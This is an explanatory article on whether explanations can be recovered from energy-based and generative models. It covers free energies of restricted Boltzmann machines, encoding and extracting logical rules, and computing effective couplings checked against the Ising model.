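# Interpretability of generative and energy-based models: can explanations be recovered?

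## What are energy-based and generative models, and what would explain one of their decisions?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as text, images or speech. An energy-based model assigns a number, called the energy, to every possible configuration of its variables and treats low-energy configurations as likely. The two classes overlap: some generative models compute an energy directly, and for many others researchers can work one out afterwards. Interpretability researchers study whether people can find out, from a model's structure and behaviour, why it produced a given output. Energy-based models are appealing for this purpose because their options can be compared directly by energy, but whether an energy explains a decision depends on what computes it.

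### From energies to probabilities

Let x stand for one configuration, for instance the values of all the pixels in a small black-and-white picture. The energy function E turns x into a single number E(x), and the model's probability for x is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

The exponential turns a low energy into a large positive weight. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E(x′)) over every configuration x′ (an integral if the variables are continuous), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) point out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that any probability density can be written in this form, so almost any function that takes x and returns one number can serve as E.

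Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible configuration, and a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. *Learning thermodynamics and topological order of the 2D XY model* (2024), which fits energy-based models to a physics model of rotating spins on a lattice, describes the sum as intractable except for small, simple systems.

Fortunately a choice between two answers does not need it. Suppose a handwritten digit has lost its left half, and what remains fits both an 8 and a 3. The model gives the completion as an 8 an energy of 0.5 and the completion as a 3 an energy of 2.0. Both probabilities have the same Z underneath, so it cancels in their ratio:

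p(8) / p(3) = exp(−0.5) / exp(−2.0) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5.

The log-odds, the natural logarithm of this ratio, equal the energy difference, 1.5. If these are the only two candidates, the 8 has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. A third candidate with energy 1.0 would lower the 8's probability to about 0.55 and the 3's to about 0.12, but their ratio would still be 4.5. The probabilities depend only on energy differences, so adding the same constant to every energy doesn't change them. Explaining why the 8 beat the 3 therefore means explaining why their energies differ by 1.5.

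Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial that treats most of the field in these terms, explain that in general the partition function depends on the input but not on the candidate output, so it isn't needed to compare predictions. They also describe how a model of whole pictures can complete a partial one. The known pixels are clamped, meaning held at their observed values, and the same energy function ranks the possibilities for the missing ones.

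Many models also contain hidden variables, which Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, defines as variables that belong to the model but not to the data. Write v for the visible variables, h for the hidden ones and E(v, h) for their joint energy. To compare two visible configurations one has to sum the hidden variables out, and the result is the free energy F:

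exp(−F(v)) = Σₕ exp(−E(v, h)).

F(v) then takes the place of E(x). *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines* (2025), a study of models trained on piano music, relies on the fact that differences in free energy give differences in log-likelihood without computing Z.

### The main families, and what each one decides

The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is the smallest model in which all of this is visible at once. It has one layer of visible units and one of hidden units, each of them 0 or 1, and connections only between the layers. Its energy is

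E(v, h) = −Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ,

where b and c are biases and W holds the connection weights. Because no hidden unit connects to another, the sum over all hidden states splits into one factor per hidden unit, and the free energy has a closed formula, which *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) gives in a version with an adjustable temperature. At temperature 1 it reads

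F(v) = −Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ log(1 + exp(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ)).

Each hidden unit in an RBM adds its own term to the free energy. Suppose there are two visible units and one hidden unit, with both weights equal to 2, a hidden bias of −3 and no visible biases. With both visible units on, the hidden unit receives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the free energy is about −1.31. With only one on, it receives −1 and the free energy is about −0.31. This difference of 1.0 makes "both on" about 2.7 times as probable as either unit alone, and one can trace that preference to the hidden unit, which responds to the pair. It is harder to determine whether the weights of trained machines amount to logical rules. An RBM's decision is usually a completed pattern, produced by clamping some visible units and sampling the rest.

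A deep energy function replaces the short formula with a many-layered neural network that still returns one number. It can score an input paired with a candidate label, and the decision is then the label with the lowest energy. It can also score a continuation of a text. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes a network that takes a candidate prediction as part of its input. The program then adjusts the candidate step by step to lower the energy. According to *Transformers Energized*, a news account of the work, the final energy also serves as a check on whether the prediction is good. But a deep energy function lacks the additive structure of the RBM, so its output isn't guaranteed to split into parts a person could name.

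Most well-known generative models are designed to avoid the partition function. Ou classes variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and autoregressive models as self-normalised, unlike energy-based models, which leave the probabilities unnormalised.

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder maps each training example to a range of plausible values for a short list of latent variables, and the decoder turns latent values back into data. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, derives it from older latent-variable models whose likelihood has a simple formula. A neural decoder makes that likelihood intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on it instead. The decision to be explained is a generated image, which the model produces by drawing latent values at random and passing them through the decoder once.

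In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random noise into images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator scores images, as an energy function does, but Dai and Du show why one should not rely on it as an energy function. When training in the original design succeeds completely, real and generated images have the same distribution and the discriminator outputs one half for everything, so its score carries no information about what makes an image likely. One could reconstruct an energy from the generator's probability density, but a GAN's generator does not provide that density.

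An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the decision to explain is its choice of the next token. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which has only one term per token in the vocabulary.

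Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that an autoregressive language model and an energy-based model of whole sequences can be converted exactly into each other, provided that nothing limits which functions the two can represent. In the conversion, a token's logit equals a score for that token by itself plus a second term, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits at the following position. Those logits contain the same kind of term, so the second term accounts for every possible continuation. Subtracting the second term from each logit and adding up the remaining scores gives the negative energy of the whole sequence. A next-token logit therefore combines the token's own score with the scores of everything that could come after it, which matters when someone explains a logit by the words just before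 it.

Dai and Du hold that one cannot in general recover the parameters of an underlying energy from an autoregressive model. This is compatible with the claim of Blondel and colleagues, because they recover the energy's value for each sequence, while Dai and Du are concerned with the compact formula that produces those values. Even a simple energy with a few pairwise terms produces next-token probabilities that depend on the whole preceding text in complicated ways. For an explanation, one would want the compact formula.

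Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, using a network that has learned to predict the noise in a corrupted example. Dai and Du show that the ideal prediction is proportional to the gradient of the data's energy at that noise level. The network therefore estimates the energy's gradient but not its value, and because its outputs are unconstrained vectors, they need not be the gradient of any energy function. The decision to be explained is the sampled image, which no single step determines.

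### What there is to explain, and how well

If the model samples its answer for the damaged digit and returns a 3, someone who asks why might want to know any of at least four things.

One question is what the model has learned, meaning which combinations of strokes have low energy in general. Another is why the model gave one output lower energy than another, which here means explaining the gap of 1.5 between the two completions. That gap favours the 8, so explaining it shows why a 3 was unlikely. A 3 appeared anyway because sampling picks the less likely completion about 18 times in 100. How the search or sampling reached the output is therefore a separate question, and it matters even when the process involves no randomness. Dai and Du warn that lowering a deep energy function step by step may miss the lowest point, and that the starting guess can significantly affect where the process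 ends.

The remaining question is which training data led to the output. Maximum-likelihood training lowers the energy of the training examples and raises the energy of configurations the model generates, so every example affects the energy landscape to some degree. A list of the hundred most influential training images of 3s would answer this question, but it wouldn't show which strokes in the damaged picture affected the output.

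People often treat an answer to one of these questions as if it answered another. Even when the question is clear, answers vary in quality, and four standards help to judge them.

An explanation must first be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the output rather than just sounding plausible. The usual test is an intervention, which deliberately changes an internal value. If the claim is that one hidden unit accounts for most of the preference for the 8, switching that unit off should shrink the gap of 1.5 by roughly the predicted amount. If the gap doesn't change, the claim is false.

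Completeness is how much the explanation covers. If its parts add up to 0.9 of the 1.5, those parts may be faithful, but 0.6 is still unexplained. Comprehensibility means a person can follow the explanation and use it, ideally to predict what the model will do with the next picture. A printout of every weight and the full calculation is perfectly faithful and complete, but for a large network nobody could use it. Most of the difficulty is in balancing completeness and comprehensibility, because shortening an explanation usually means leaving something out.

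An explanation is unique if no other explanation fits the evidence, apart from versions with harmless changes such as renumbered hidden units. If two incompatible explanations predict the behaviour equally well, we learn less from finding one of them than it seems. Researchers have proofs about when this happens, and these proofs matter most for large models.

### Any classifier is an energy-based model

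Grathwohl and colleagues argue that an ordinary image classifier can be treated as an energy-based model. The classifier computes one logit f(x)[y] for each label y and applies the softmax. If we define the energy of an image x and label y as the negative logit, E(x, y) = −f(x)[y], then the probability of the label given the image is exp(−E(x, y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels, which is the same softmax. No weights change, so calling the classifier "energy-based" makes it no easier to interpret. The energy gap between "cat" and "dog" is the old logit gap with its sign reversed, and the reasons for it are still spread over the same layers.

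The rewriting does add an energy for the image itself, E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]), obtained by summing over the labels. This gives an unnormalised estimate of how likely the image is. Ordinary training does not determine this energy, because adding 10 to every logit for an image lowers its energy by 10 but leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom to train the network to model images as well as labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their model reached 92.9 per cent accuracy, against 95.8 for a conventional classifier. On the related CIFAR-100, its confidence matched its error rate far better than that of a baseline with the same architecture. This better match is a real improvement, but it does not explain why the network scores a particular photograph as a cat.

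The same approach works on language models. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) computes this energy from the next-token logits at each position and treats a low value as confidence. In tests on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the average energy of the tokens that stated the model's moves correlated with how much the reward varied across a group of attempts (rank correlation 0.54), while the energy of its reasoning tokens had no correlation distinguishable from noise. Energy is therefore a useful diagnostic in this setting, but the formula alone does not justify reading low energy as confidence. With a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 10 and 10 make both tokens equally likely and give an energy of about −10.7, while logits of 5 and 0 make one token 99 per cent likely but give a higher energy, about −5.0.

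## Can logical rules be read out of a Boltzmann machine?

A logical formula is true for some configurations of its variables and false for others, and an energy function ranks the same configurations. A restricted Boltzmann machine stores a formula if its weights give the lowest energy to exactly the configurations that make the formula true. Such weights provably exist for any formula, so it is reasonable to ask whether a machine trained on data stores formulas too. Extracting formulas from trained weights is harder than encoding them, and the methods for it are approximate.

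The rules are written in propositional logic, where each variable stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", A → B means "if A then B", and A ↔ B means that A and B have the same truth value. Giving every variable a truth value corresponds to switching each visible unit of the machine on or off.

### Penalty Logic

Gadi Pinkas's Penalty Logic, from the 1990s, gives each formula a weight, which is the penalty for violating it. The energy of a configuration rises with the total penalty of the formulas it violates. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, repeat one of Pinkas's examples, which has four variables: n for "this is Nixon", r for "Republican", q for "Quaker" and p for "pacifist". The rules n → r and n → q have weight 1000. The rules r → ¬p (Republicans tend not to be pacifists) and q →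 p (Quakers tend to be pacifists) have weight 10.

If n is true, making r or q false adds at least 1000 to the energy, so Nixon is both a Republican and a Quaker in the lowest-energy configurations. One of the two weak rules is then violated whatever the value of p. Violating either adds 10, so the energy is the same whether or not Nixon was a pacifist. We can explain this tie by naming the two rules that produce it, which is the kind of explanation one would like from a trained model.

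Pinkas stored such formulas in higher-order Hopfield networks. A Hopfield network is a set of two-valued units with symmetric connections and an energy function, and "higher-order" means that some energy terms multiply three or more units together instead of two. Take the formula (x ⊕ y) ↔ z, where ⊕ is exclusive or, so that z has to be true exactly when one of x and y is true and the other false. Its Penalty Logic energy is

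4xyz − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + x + y + z,

which equals 0 when the formula is true and 1 when it is false. The term 4xyz joins three units at once. One can replace it with pairwise terms by adding hidden variables, but d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, a survey of methods that combine logic with neural networks, call this conversion computationally expensive. Tran and colleagues add that some of the new connections can join two hidden variables, which an RBM does not allow.

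### One hidden unit for each clause

Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Logical Boltzmann Machines*, found a translation that leads straight to an RBM. It starts from the fact that one can rewrite any formula as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a conjunctive clause: some variables and some negated variables, all joined by "and". Clause j gets one hidden unit hⱼ, and the energy of the machine is

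E(x, h) = −Σⱼ hⱼ (sum of clause j's positive variables − sum of its negated variables − number of its positive variables + ε),

with ε between 0 and 1.

The clause x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃, with ε set to 0.5, shows why this works. The bracket is x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2 + 0.5, which equals 0.5 when x₁ and x₂ are on and x₃ is off. Each variable with the wrong value lowers it by 1, so in every other case it is −0.5 or less. At the lowest energy, a hidden unit is on only if its bracket is positive, so this unit contributes −0.5 to the energy when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. ε must be above 0 for a true clause to lower the energy, and at most 1 so that a clause with one wrong variable does not.

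Adding up the clauses gives the theorem that the formula's truth value, 1 or 0, equals −(1/ε) times the energy minimized over the hidden units. This holds only if no configuration makes more than one clause true. Consider a ∨ b, written as the two clauses a and b. If both variables are true, both hidden units switch on and the energy is −2ε, against −ε when only one variable is true. The machine then ranks the first case higher, although the formula is equally true in both. Rewriting the formula as a ∨ (¬a ∧ b) removes the double count. Tran and d'Avila Garcez call this form, in which at most one clause can be true, a strict disjunctive normal form.

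Every formula has a strict form, because we can write a clause for each true line of its truth table. For a ∨ b ∨ c that takes seven clauses. Tran and d'Avila Garcez give a shorter method, which adds to each alternative the condition that the earlier ones are false: a ∨ (¬a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c). An if-then rule with n conditions and a single conclusion then needs only n + 1 clauses. Converting an arbitrary formula can still take a lot of computation. When the knowledge is a list of separate constraints, Tran and colleagues convert each one by itself and add the energies. The lowest energy is then −ε times the number of constraints that hold, so it reaches −Mε only when all M hold. They write the rules of a four-by-four Sudoku as such constraints. A person supplies these rules, which is much easier than learning them from solved puzzles.

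The construction also covers weighted formulas, since multiplying a clause's weights and bias by w multiplies its energy by w. The small machine in the previous section, with weights of 2 from two visible units and a hidden bias of −3, encodes the clause v₁ ∧ v₂ with weight 2 and ε = 0.5, because 2 × (−2 + 0.5) = −3.

In strict form the exclusive-or formula (x ⊕ y) ↔ z has four clauses, and therefore four hidden units. With ε = 0.5 their energy terms are:

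- for ¬x ∧ ¬y ∧ ¬z: −h₁(−x − y − z + 0.5)
- for x ∧ y ∧ ¬z: −h₂(x + y − z − 1.5)
- for x ∧ ¬y ∧ z: −h₃(x − y + z − 1.5)
- for ¬x ∧ y ∧ z: −h₄(−x + y + z − 1.5)

| x | y | z | Formula | Hidden unit on | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | true | h₁ | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | false | none | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false | none | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | h₄ | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | false | none | 0 |
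| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | h₃ | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | h₂ | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | false | none | 0 |

Both the 2021 paper and the 2025 chapter print the h₂ bracket a second time in place of the h₃ bracket. The printed formula would give (1, 0, 1) an energy of 0 and (1, 1, 0) an energy of −1, which contradicts the truth table.

Any of the variables can be clamped, and the machine fills in the rest. With x and z clamped on, y is more likely to be off because h₃ responds to x ∧ ¬y ∧ z. Inference can run in either direction, so a machine that encodes A → B can be used to derive B from A, or ¬A from ¬B.

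The theorem is about the lowest energy, but an RBM samples from probabilities that depend on the free energy. The difference is large when the weights are small. With the weights above and a temperature of 1, a configuration that satisfies the exclusive-or formula is only about 1.08 times as likely as one that breaks it, so about 52 per cent of samples satisfy the formula. Tran and d'Avila Garcez therefore multiply the weights and biases by a factor c, which they call a confidence value. At c = 5 about 91 per cent of samples satisfy the formula, and at c = 10 more than 99 per cent do. The free energy divided by −cε equals the truth value only in the limit as c goes to infinity.

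### How well the machines reason and learn

Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested the machines' reasoning on formulas in which M variables must all be true and at least one of N others must be true. They searched for solutions with Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing the hidden units at random given the visible ones and drawing the visible units at random given the hidden ones. With c = 5, they accepted a sample as a solution if its free energy was no higher than a single true clause would give.

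All accepted samples satisfied the formula. With M = 20 and N = 10, the machine found all 1,023 solutions in about 68 seconds, after about 7.5 million samples, less than 1 per cent of the roughly one billion possible configurations. With 40 variables it needed 0.37 per cent of about a trillion configurations, which is still around four billion samples.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The formulas are very easy, since anyone can list the solutions by setting the M variables to true and going through every combination of the rest. The perfect accuracy follows from the acceptance test, which is reliable only for formulas of modest size. At c = 5, a clause with one wrong variable still lowers the free energy by about 0.08. With 33 or more optional variables, such clauses would together lower it by more than one true clause does, and the test would accept a configuration in which none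 of the optional variables is true. A larger c would fix this, but it would also make the energy landscape steeper and harder to search.

Tran and colleagues report that Gibbs sampling struggled with harder formulas. On random satisfiability problems, where the task is to find a configuration that meets a long list of constraints, it worked below 40 variables but often got stuck in local minima on larger problems. Gradient methods also got stuck, especially above 20 variables. Two general-purpose optimisers, dual annealing and differential evolution, solved problems with up to 100 variables, which the chapter describes as well below what symbolic solvers can do. On six problems with 1,260 constraints each, where the aim was to satisfy as many as possible, the symbolic solver Loandra satisfied 1,089 on average and the Boltzmann machine 1,079. So a formula may be fully readable from the weights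 even when the machine fails to find a configuration that satisfies it.

In the learning experiments, Tran and d'Avila Garcez started from rules and then trained on seven standard data sets, including ones on molecules that may cause mutations, chess endgames and four properties of candidate Alzheimer's drugs. They turned 2.5 or 10 per cent of the available clauses into hidden units, added 50 more with random weights, and trained the whole network. They compared it with Aleph, a purely symbolic learner; CILP++, which builds rules into a different type of neural network; and a plain RBM with 100 hidden units and no initial rules.

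The logical machine had the highest accuracy on five of the seven data sets. Three of its leads over the plain RBM were small: 96.28 per cent against 95.55 on the mutation data, 99.80 against 99.70 on chess, and 89.43 against 89.14 on data about university departments. The 95 per cent intervals that Tran and colleagues report overlap in all three cases. Its leads over the plain RBM were clearer on two of the Alzheimer's tasks, at 71.84 against 68.54 and 84.95 against 82.71. Aleph was the most accurate on one of the remaining tasks and the plain RBM on the other.

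For interpretability, it matters more that training could change every weight, including those that initially encoded rules. Tran and colleagues count this as an advantage because data can correct a bad rule. But after training, a hidden unit that initially encoded a clause may no longer do so, and the experiments measured accuracy, but not how many of the original clauses could still be read from the network.

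Tran and colleagues also placed a logical machine on top of deep networks that recognise objects in photographs. Its single rule is that, for two objects of known types, one is part of the other exactly when objects of the first type are normally parts of objects of the second, as screens are of televisions. The combined system was slightly better than three other logic-based systems at naming object types (an area under the curve of 0.828, where 1 is perfect, against 0.816 for the next best) and about as good as the best of them at detecting parts. A person can read the rule in the top layer, which explains why the system concludes that this screen belongs to that television, but the truth value of "this is a screen" still comes from a deep network that nobody has translated into rules.

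### Reading rules from trained weights

Paass (2013), in *Integrating Probabilistic Rules into Neural Networks*, describes a network that combines hand-written rules with learned associations. A rule such as "if B, then C with probability q" becomes an energy term that is zero when B is false, lowers the energy when B and C are both true, and raises it when B is true and C is false. In his economics example, rules from theory connect taxes, the deficit, interest rates and share prices, while four hidden units learn from data how taxes, employment, production and share prices are related. One can look up what each rule contributes, but Paass writes that the hidden units "have no simple symbolic interpretation".

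Confidence rules, which Tran and d'Avila Garcez developed before logical Boltzmann machines, are an attempt to extract logical rules from a trained network. In each rule, a hidden unit is true exactly when a conjunction of the units below it is true, and a number indicates how strongly the rule holds in the network. Extracting a rule requires finding the conjunction that best fits the hidden unit's weights, and trained weights never fit exactly.

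Reading a rule from a hidden unit can lose the effect of its small weights. Suppose a trained unit has weights of 2.2, 1.8, −2.0 and 0.9 from x₁ to x₄, and a bias of −3. The first three weights are close to 2 in size, so a natural reading is x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ with strength 2, ignoring x₄. (If fit is measured by squared error, it is best to drop any weight smaller than half the rule's strength.) The rule matches the unit's more likely state on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. The exception is when x₁ and x₄ are on and x₂ and x₃ are off. The rule is then false, but the unit's total input is 0.1, so it is slightly more likely to be on than off. One error in 16 seems tolerable, but a unit that takes an image as input may have hundreds of small weights, and fifty ignored weights of 0.1 can together contribute 5, more than enough to override the rule.

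A deep belief network is a stack of RBMs in which the hidden units of each machine serve as the visible units of the next. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues report that extracting conjunctive clauses from the first layer is fast and effective, but that extraction from higher layers loses accuracy. They don't give the size of the loss or the number of rules, so the survey doesn't show whether the first-layer rules are few enough to read. Accuracy probably falls because second-layer rules are about first-layer units, whose own readings are already approximate. If each reading is right 15 times in 16 and the errors are independent, a rule that uses three of them will have at least one wrong input about 18 per cent of the time.

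Another method extracts rules from a network's inputs and outputs instead of its weights. Kamada, Ichimura and Harada (2018), in *Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Medical Examination Data*, trained a deep belief network to predict cancer from about 100,000 health-check records in Hiroshima, each with blood tests and medical images. The network reached 95.5 per cent accuracy on test cases for lung cancer and 94.3 per cent for stomach cancer, and a later correction step raised both to about 98 per cent. They then fed cases into the network and gave the inputs and the network's outputs to C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, so each path through it is an if-then rule.

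This step used data from about 400 people who had blood tests but no CT or MRI scan. Kamada and colleagues replaced the missing scans with an averaged image without disease. This produced 18 rules, six for lung cancer and twelve for stomach cancer, in terms a doctor can follow. For example, if the white-cell count, albumin and total protein are all outside the normal range, the network's estimated probability of lung cancer is between 35 and 50 per cent.

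Kamada and colleagues report that the rules are 98.2 per cent accurate and write that this is no better than the network. But this is slightly higher than the figures they report for the network on the main test set, so the rule and network figures can't come from the same comparison, and it remains unknown how much accuracy is lost when the network is converted into rules. The baseline for the 98.2 per cent is also high. Their example tree assigns 367 of its 401 cases to one class, so always choosing that class would be right about nine times in ten.

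The rules can also conflict. Under one of the lung rules, an abnormal white-cell count puts the probability between 20 and 35 per cent, and under another, abnormal white-cell and red-cell counts put it above 50. A patient with both abnormalities fits both rules, and the list gives no order of priority. The strict form exists to prevent such overlaps. More basically, C4.5 receives only inputs and outputs, so the rules describe how the network behaved on these 400 people without showing which hidden units produced the behaviour. A network with a quite different internal structure could yield the same tree. The rules might still be useful medically, though Kamada and colleagues say that experts need to check them.

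### Why the two directions differ

The proof that rules can be written into a Boltzmann machine relies on the designer choosing the weights. Each clause produces connections of equal strength and a bias that fits them, and substitution confirms that the lowest energies fall where they should. Training may not produce weights in that pattern. Tran and colleagues note that earlier attempts to encode and extract rules in RBMs lack a proof of soundness, meaning a guarantee that the rules and the network agree.

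Every trained RBM with binary units can be described by exact rules, but there are generally too many of them to be useful. The rules can be written as one clause for each configuration of the visible units, weighted according to its free energy. For a picture of 100 pixels, that means 2^100 clauses, which are as impractical to list as the terms of the partition function are to sum. Even a single hidden unit can require a long list. A unit with a bias of −9 and ten inputs, each with a weight of 2, has a positive total input whenever at least five of the ten are on. That rule fits in one short English sentence, but writing it as a list of alternative conjunctions takes 252 clauses, one for each way of choosing five inputs out of ten. Anyone extracting rules therefore has to accept errors, a list too long to read, or a richer language than conjunctions.

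A defender of rule extraction can reply that training may lead to the rule form by itself, and Tran and colleagues make a version of this argument. If the training data contain every configuration that satisfies some unknown formula, each equally often, maximum-likelihood training pushes the machine to give those configurations equal probability and all others almost none. A logical machine for the formula with a very large confidence value assigns probabilities this way, so the rule form is one of the solutions that training could reach.

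According to the chapter, the RBM "may not always converge" to the formula because the training objective has more than one local minimum. The requirement for complete data is at least as serious a problem. If the example (1, 1, 0) never appears in the exclusive-or data, the best-fitting machine gives it almost no probability, and the rules read from it describe the training examples instead of the formula behind them. Most real data sets lack nearly all the valid configurations.

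Even perfect training on complete data would not settle what the hidden units mean. Tran and d'Avila Garcez compare their own machine for the exclusive-or formula with an RBM built by Penalty Logic, which also has four hidden units. At the lowest energy, the Penalty Logic units respond to x ∧ y ∧ ¬z, x ∧ ¬y, y ∧ z, and x ∧ z. Only the first has a counterpart in their machine. When x, y and z are all true, the formula is false but two of the Penalty Logic units are on, and the visible biases cancel their effect. The Penalty Logic machine still separates true from false configurations just as well, and with its weights scaled up it fits the complete data equally closely. A person who read clauses off its hidden units one at a time would get the formula wrong. Certain symmetries of the weights can also change what a hidden unit stands for without changing the model's behaviour. The interactions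 between x, y and z are the same in both machines after minimising over the hidden units, so a physicist would compute these effective couplings instead of interpreting the hidden units.

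## Can learned interactions be computed from a model's weights?

One can write the free energy of a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) as a sum of direct interactions between its visible variables. An exact formula gives these interactions, called effective couplings, for any RBM with binary units, so in one sense they can be computed from the weights. It is less certain that the couplings describe the data and not only the machine, or that a person can use a list of them.

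### From weights to couplings

Besides the visible biases, the free energy F(v) from the first section contains one term for each hidden unit, −log(1 + exp(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ)), where the 1 comes from the unit being off and the exponential from its being on. The logarithm mixes the visible units together. But each vᵢ is 0 or 1, and any function of such variables is exactly equal to a polynomial:

−F(v) = A₀ + Σ Aᵢvᵢ + Σ Aᵢₖvᵢvₖ + Σ Aᵢₖₗvᵢvₖvₗ + …,

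where each sum counts every pair or triple once and the last term is the product of all the variables. A positive coefficient lowers the energy when all of its variables are on.

To find the coefficients, switch the units on a few at a time. With everything off, −F equals A₀. Switching on unit i alone adds Aᵢ. Switching on i and k together adds Aᵢ + Aₖ + Aᵢₖ, so the pairwise coupling Aᵢₖ is whatever the pair gains beyond the two separate gains. For the RBM it comes to

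Aᵢₖ = Σⱼ log [ (1 + exp(cⱼ))(1 + exp(cⱼ + Wᵢⱼ + Wₖⱼ)) / ((1 + exp(cⱼ + Wᵢⱼ))(1 + exp(cⱼ + Wₖⱼ))) ].

The visible biases cancel. A hidden unit contributes positively if its weights to the two visible units have the same sign, and negatively if the signs differ.

For the earlier example of a small machine with one hidden unit, a hidden bias of −3 and two weights of 2, the formula gives a pairwise term of log[(1 + e⁻³)(1 + e) / (1 + e⁻¹)²], or about 0.74. The two single-variable terms are about 0.26 each and the constant is 0.05, so all four terms add up to 1.31, the magnitude of the free energy with both visible units on. Most of the preference for "both on" is a true pairwise effect, and the rest arises because the hidden unit already responds a little to one input.

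A three-variable term measures how much the coupling between two visible units changes when a third visible unit switches on. If the third unit has a weight of −2 to the same hidden unit, switching it on reduces the coupling between the first two from 0.74 to 0.22, so the three-variable term is about −0.51. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern of alternating sums.

Cossu, Del Debbio and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters*, derived the pairwise formula by expanding the free energy in powers of the weights and then summing the infinite series. Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, got there in one step. They define the interaction between two variables as

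log [ p(1,1) p(0,0) / (p(1,0) p(0,1)) ],

where the brackets hold the values of the two variables and all the others are 0. The partition function cancels, and substituting the RBM's probabilities gives the formula above. Because the definition does not mention hidden units, one can also apply it to raw data.

*Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables* (Bulso and Roudi, 2021) extended the expansion to other kinds of hidden unit. A group of visible units can have a joint interaction only if at least one hidden unit connects to all of them, so limiting each hidden unit to five connections rules out interactions above fifth order. Without such a limit, the machine will in general have terms of every order, unless its hidden units respond linearly to their input (with Gaussian noise), in which case it has only single and pairwise terms.

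Bulso and Roudi show that when the weights are small, the pairwise coupling between variables i and k is close to Σⱼ κⱼWᵢⱼWₖⱼ, where κⱼ is the variance of hidden unit j when it receives no input. They also show that an interaction among s variables then shrinks roughly like the s-th power of a typical weight, so higher-order interactions are weak. The approximation for the pairwise coupling fails when the weights are large. For the small machine, it gives 0.18 instead of 0.74.

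### Recovering couplings that are already known

Physicists test the method on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, because its true couplings are known, unlike those in a set of photographs. The model is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Only neighbouring spins interact, and they tend to agree. The coupling between neighbours is 1/T, where T is the temperature. A simulation can produce as many configurations as needed, and an RBM trains on them without information about which spins are neighbours.

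Recovering a coupling is harder than measuring a correlation. In a row of three spins with a coupling of 1 between neighbours, the end spins do not interact, but they have a correlation of 0.58 because both tend to align with the middle one.

Cossu and colleagues trained machines with 64 visible and 64 hidden units on an 8×8 grid, using 100,000 configurations at each of 13 temperatures from 1.8 to 3.0. This range includes the critical temperature of about 2.27, below which most of the spins line up. They list every pair twice, so the true value for neighbours in their convention is 1/(2T). They divide the formula's result by 4 to account for the change from 0/1 to ±1, and by another 2 for the double listing. At every temperature, the recovered couplings clustered around the true value for neighbours and around zero for other pairs. The average over neighbours agreed with 1/(2T) within the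 error bars.

On a 16×16 grid at T = 1.8, Cossu and colleagues recovered an average coupling between neighbours of 0.258 ± 0.017, against a true value of 0.277. They count this as agreement within two standard deviations. But for the smaller grid, their error bar is the spread of the individual couplings, which is much wider than the uncertainty of their average. If the same is true here, chance is unlikely to explain why the average over 512 neighbouring pairs is about 7 per cent too low. The likely reason, which they give themselves, is that the likelihood was still rising when they stopped training.

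Training time also affects which couplings appear. At T = 2.2 the couplings had no visible structure in the first epochs (passes through the data). Couplings between neighbouring spins then emerged, along with spurious ones between more distant spins, which faded only towards the end of training. The formula was exact throughout, so the couplings found halfway through correctly described the half-trained machine, even though some of them don't exist in the magnet. They would mislead a physicist studying the magnet, but not someone who wants to know why the machine prefers one configuration to another.

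Couplings that are accurate on average can still give wrong energies for particular configurations. Cossu and colleagues compared the machine's energy with the true energy for all 64 states of a six-spin chain. After full training, the difference should be the same for every state, but it averaged −10.56 with a standard deviation of 0.55. An energy error of 0.55 changes a relative probability by a factor of about 1.7.

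Beentjes and Khamseh tested whether the RBM is needed by estimating couplings on the 8×8 grid directly from the data, counting how often the relevant configurations occur. At low temperatures 100,000 samples were enough. But their definition requires the other 62 spins to be down, which almost never happens at high temperatures. At T = 2.6 only about nine samples in 100,000 had a given pair up and everything else down, and at T = 3.0 they needed eight million samples for a stable estimate. The RBM did well at these temperatures with far fewer samples, because its weights let it assign probabilities to configurations that are rare in its training data. It was harder to train at low temperatures, where the couplings are strong and training tends to get stuck.

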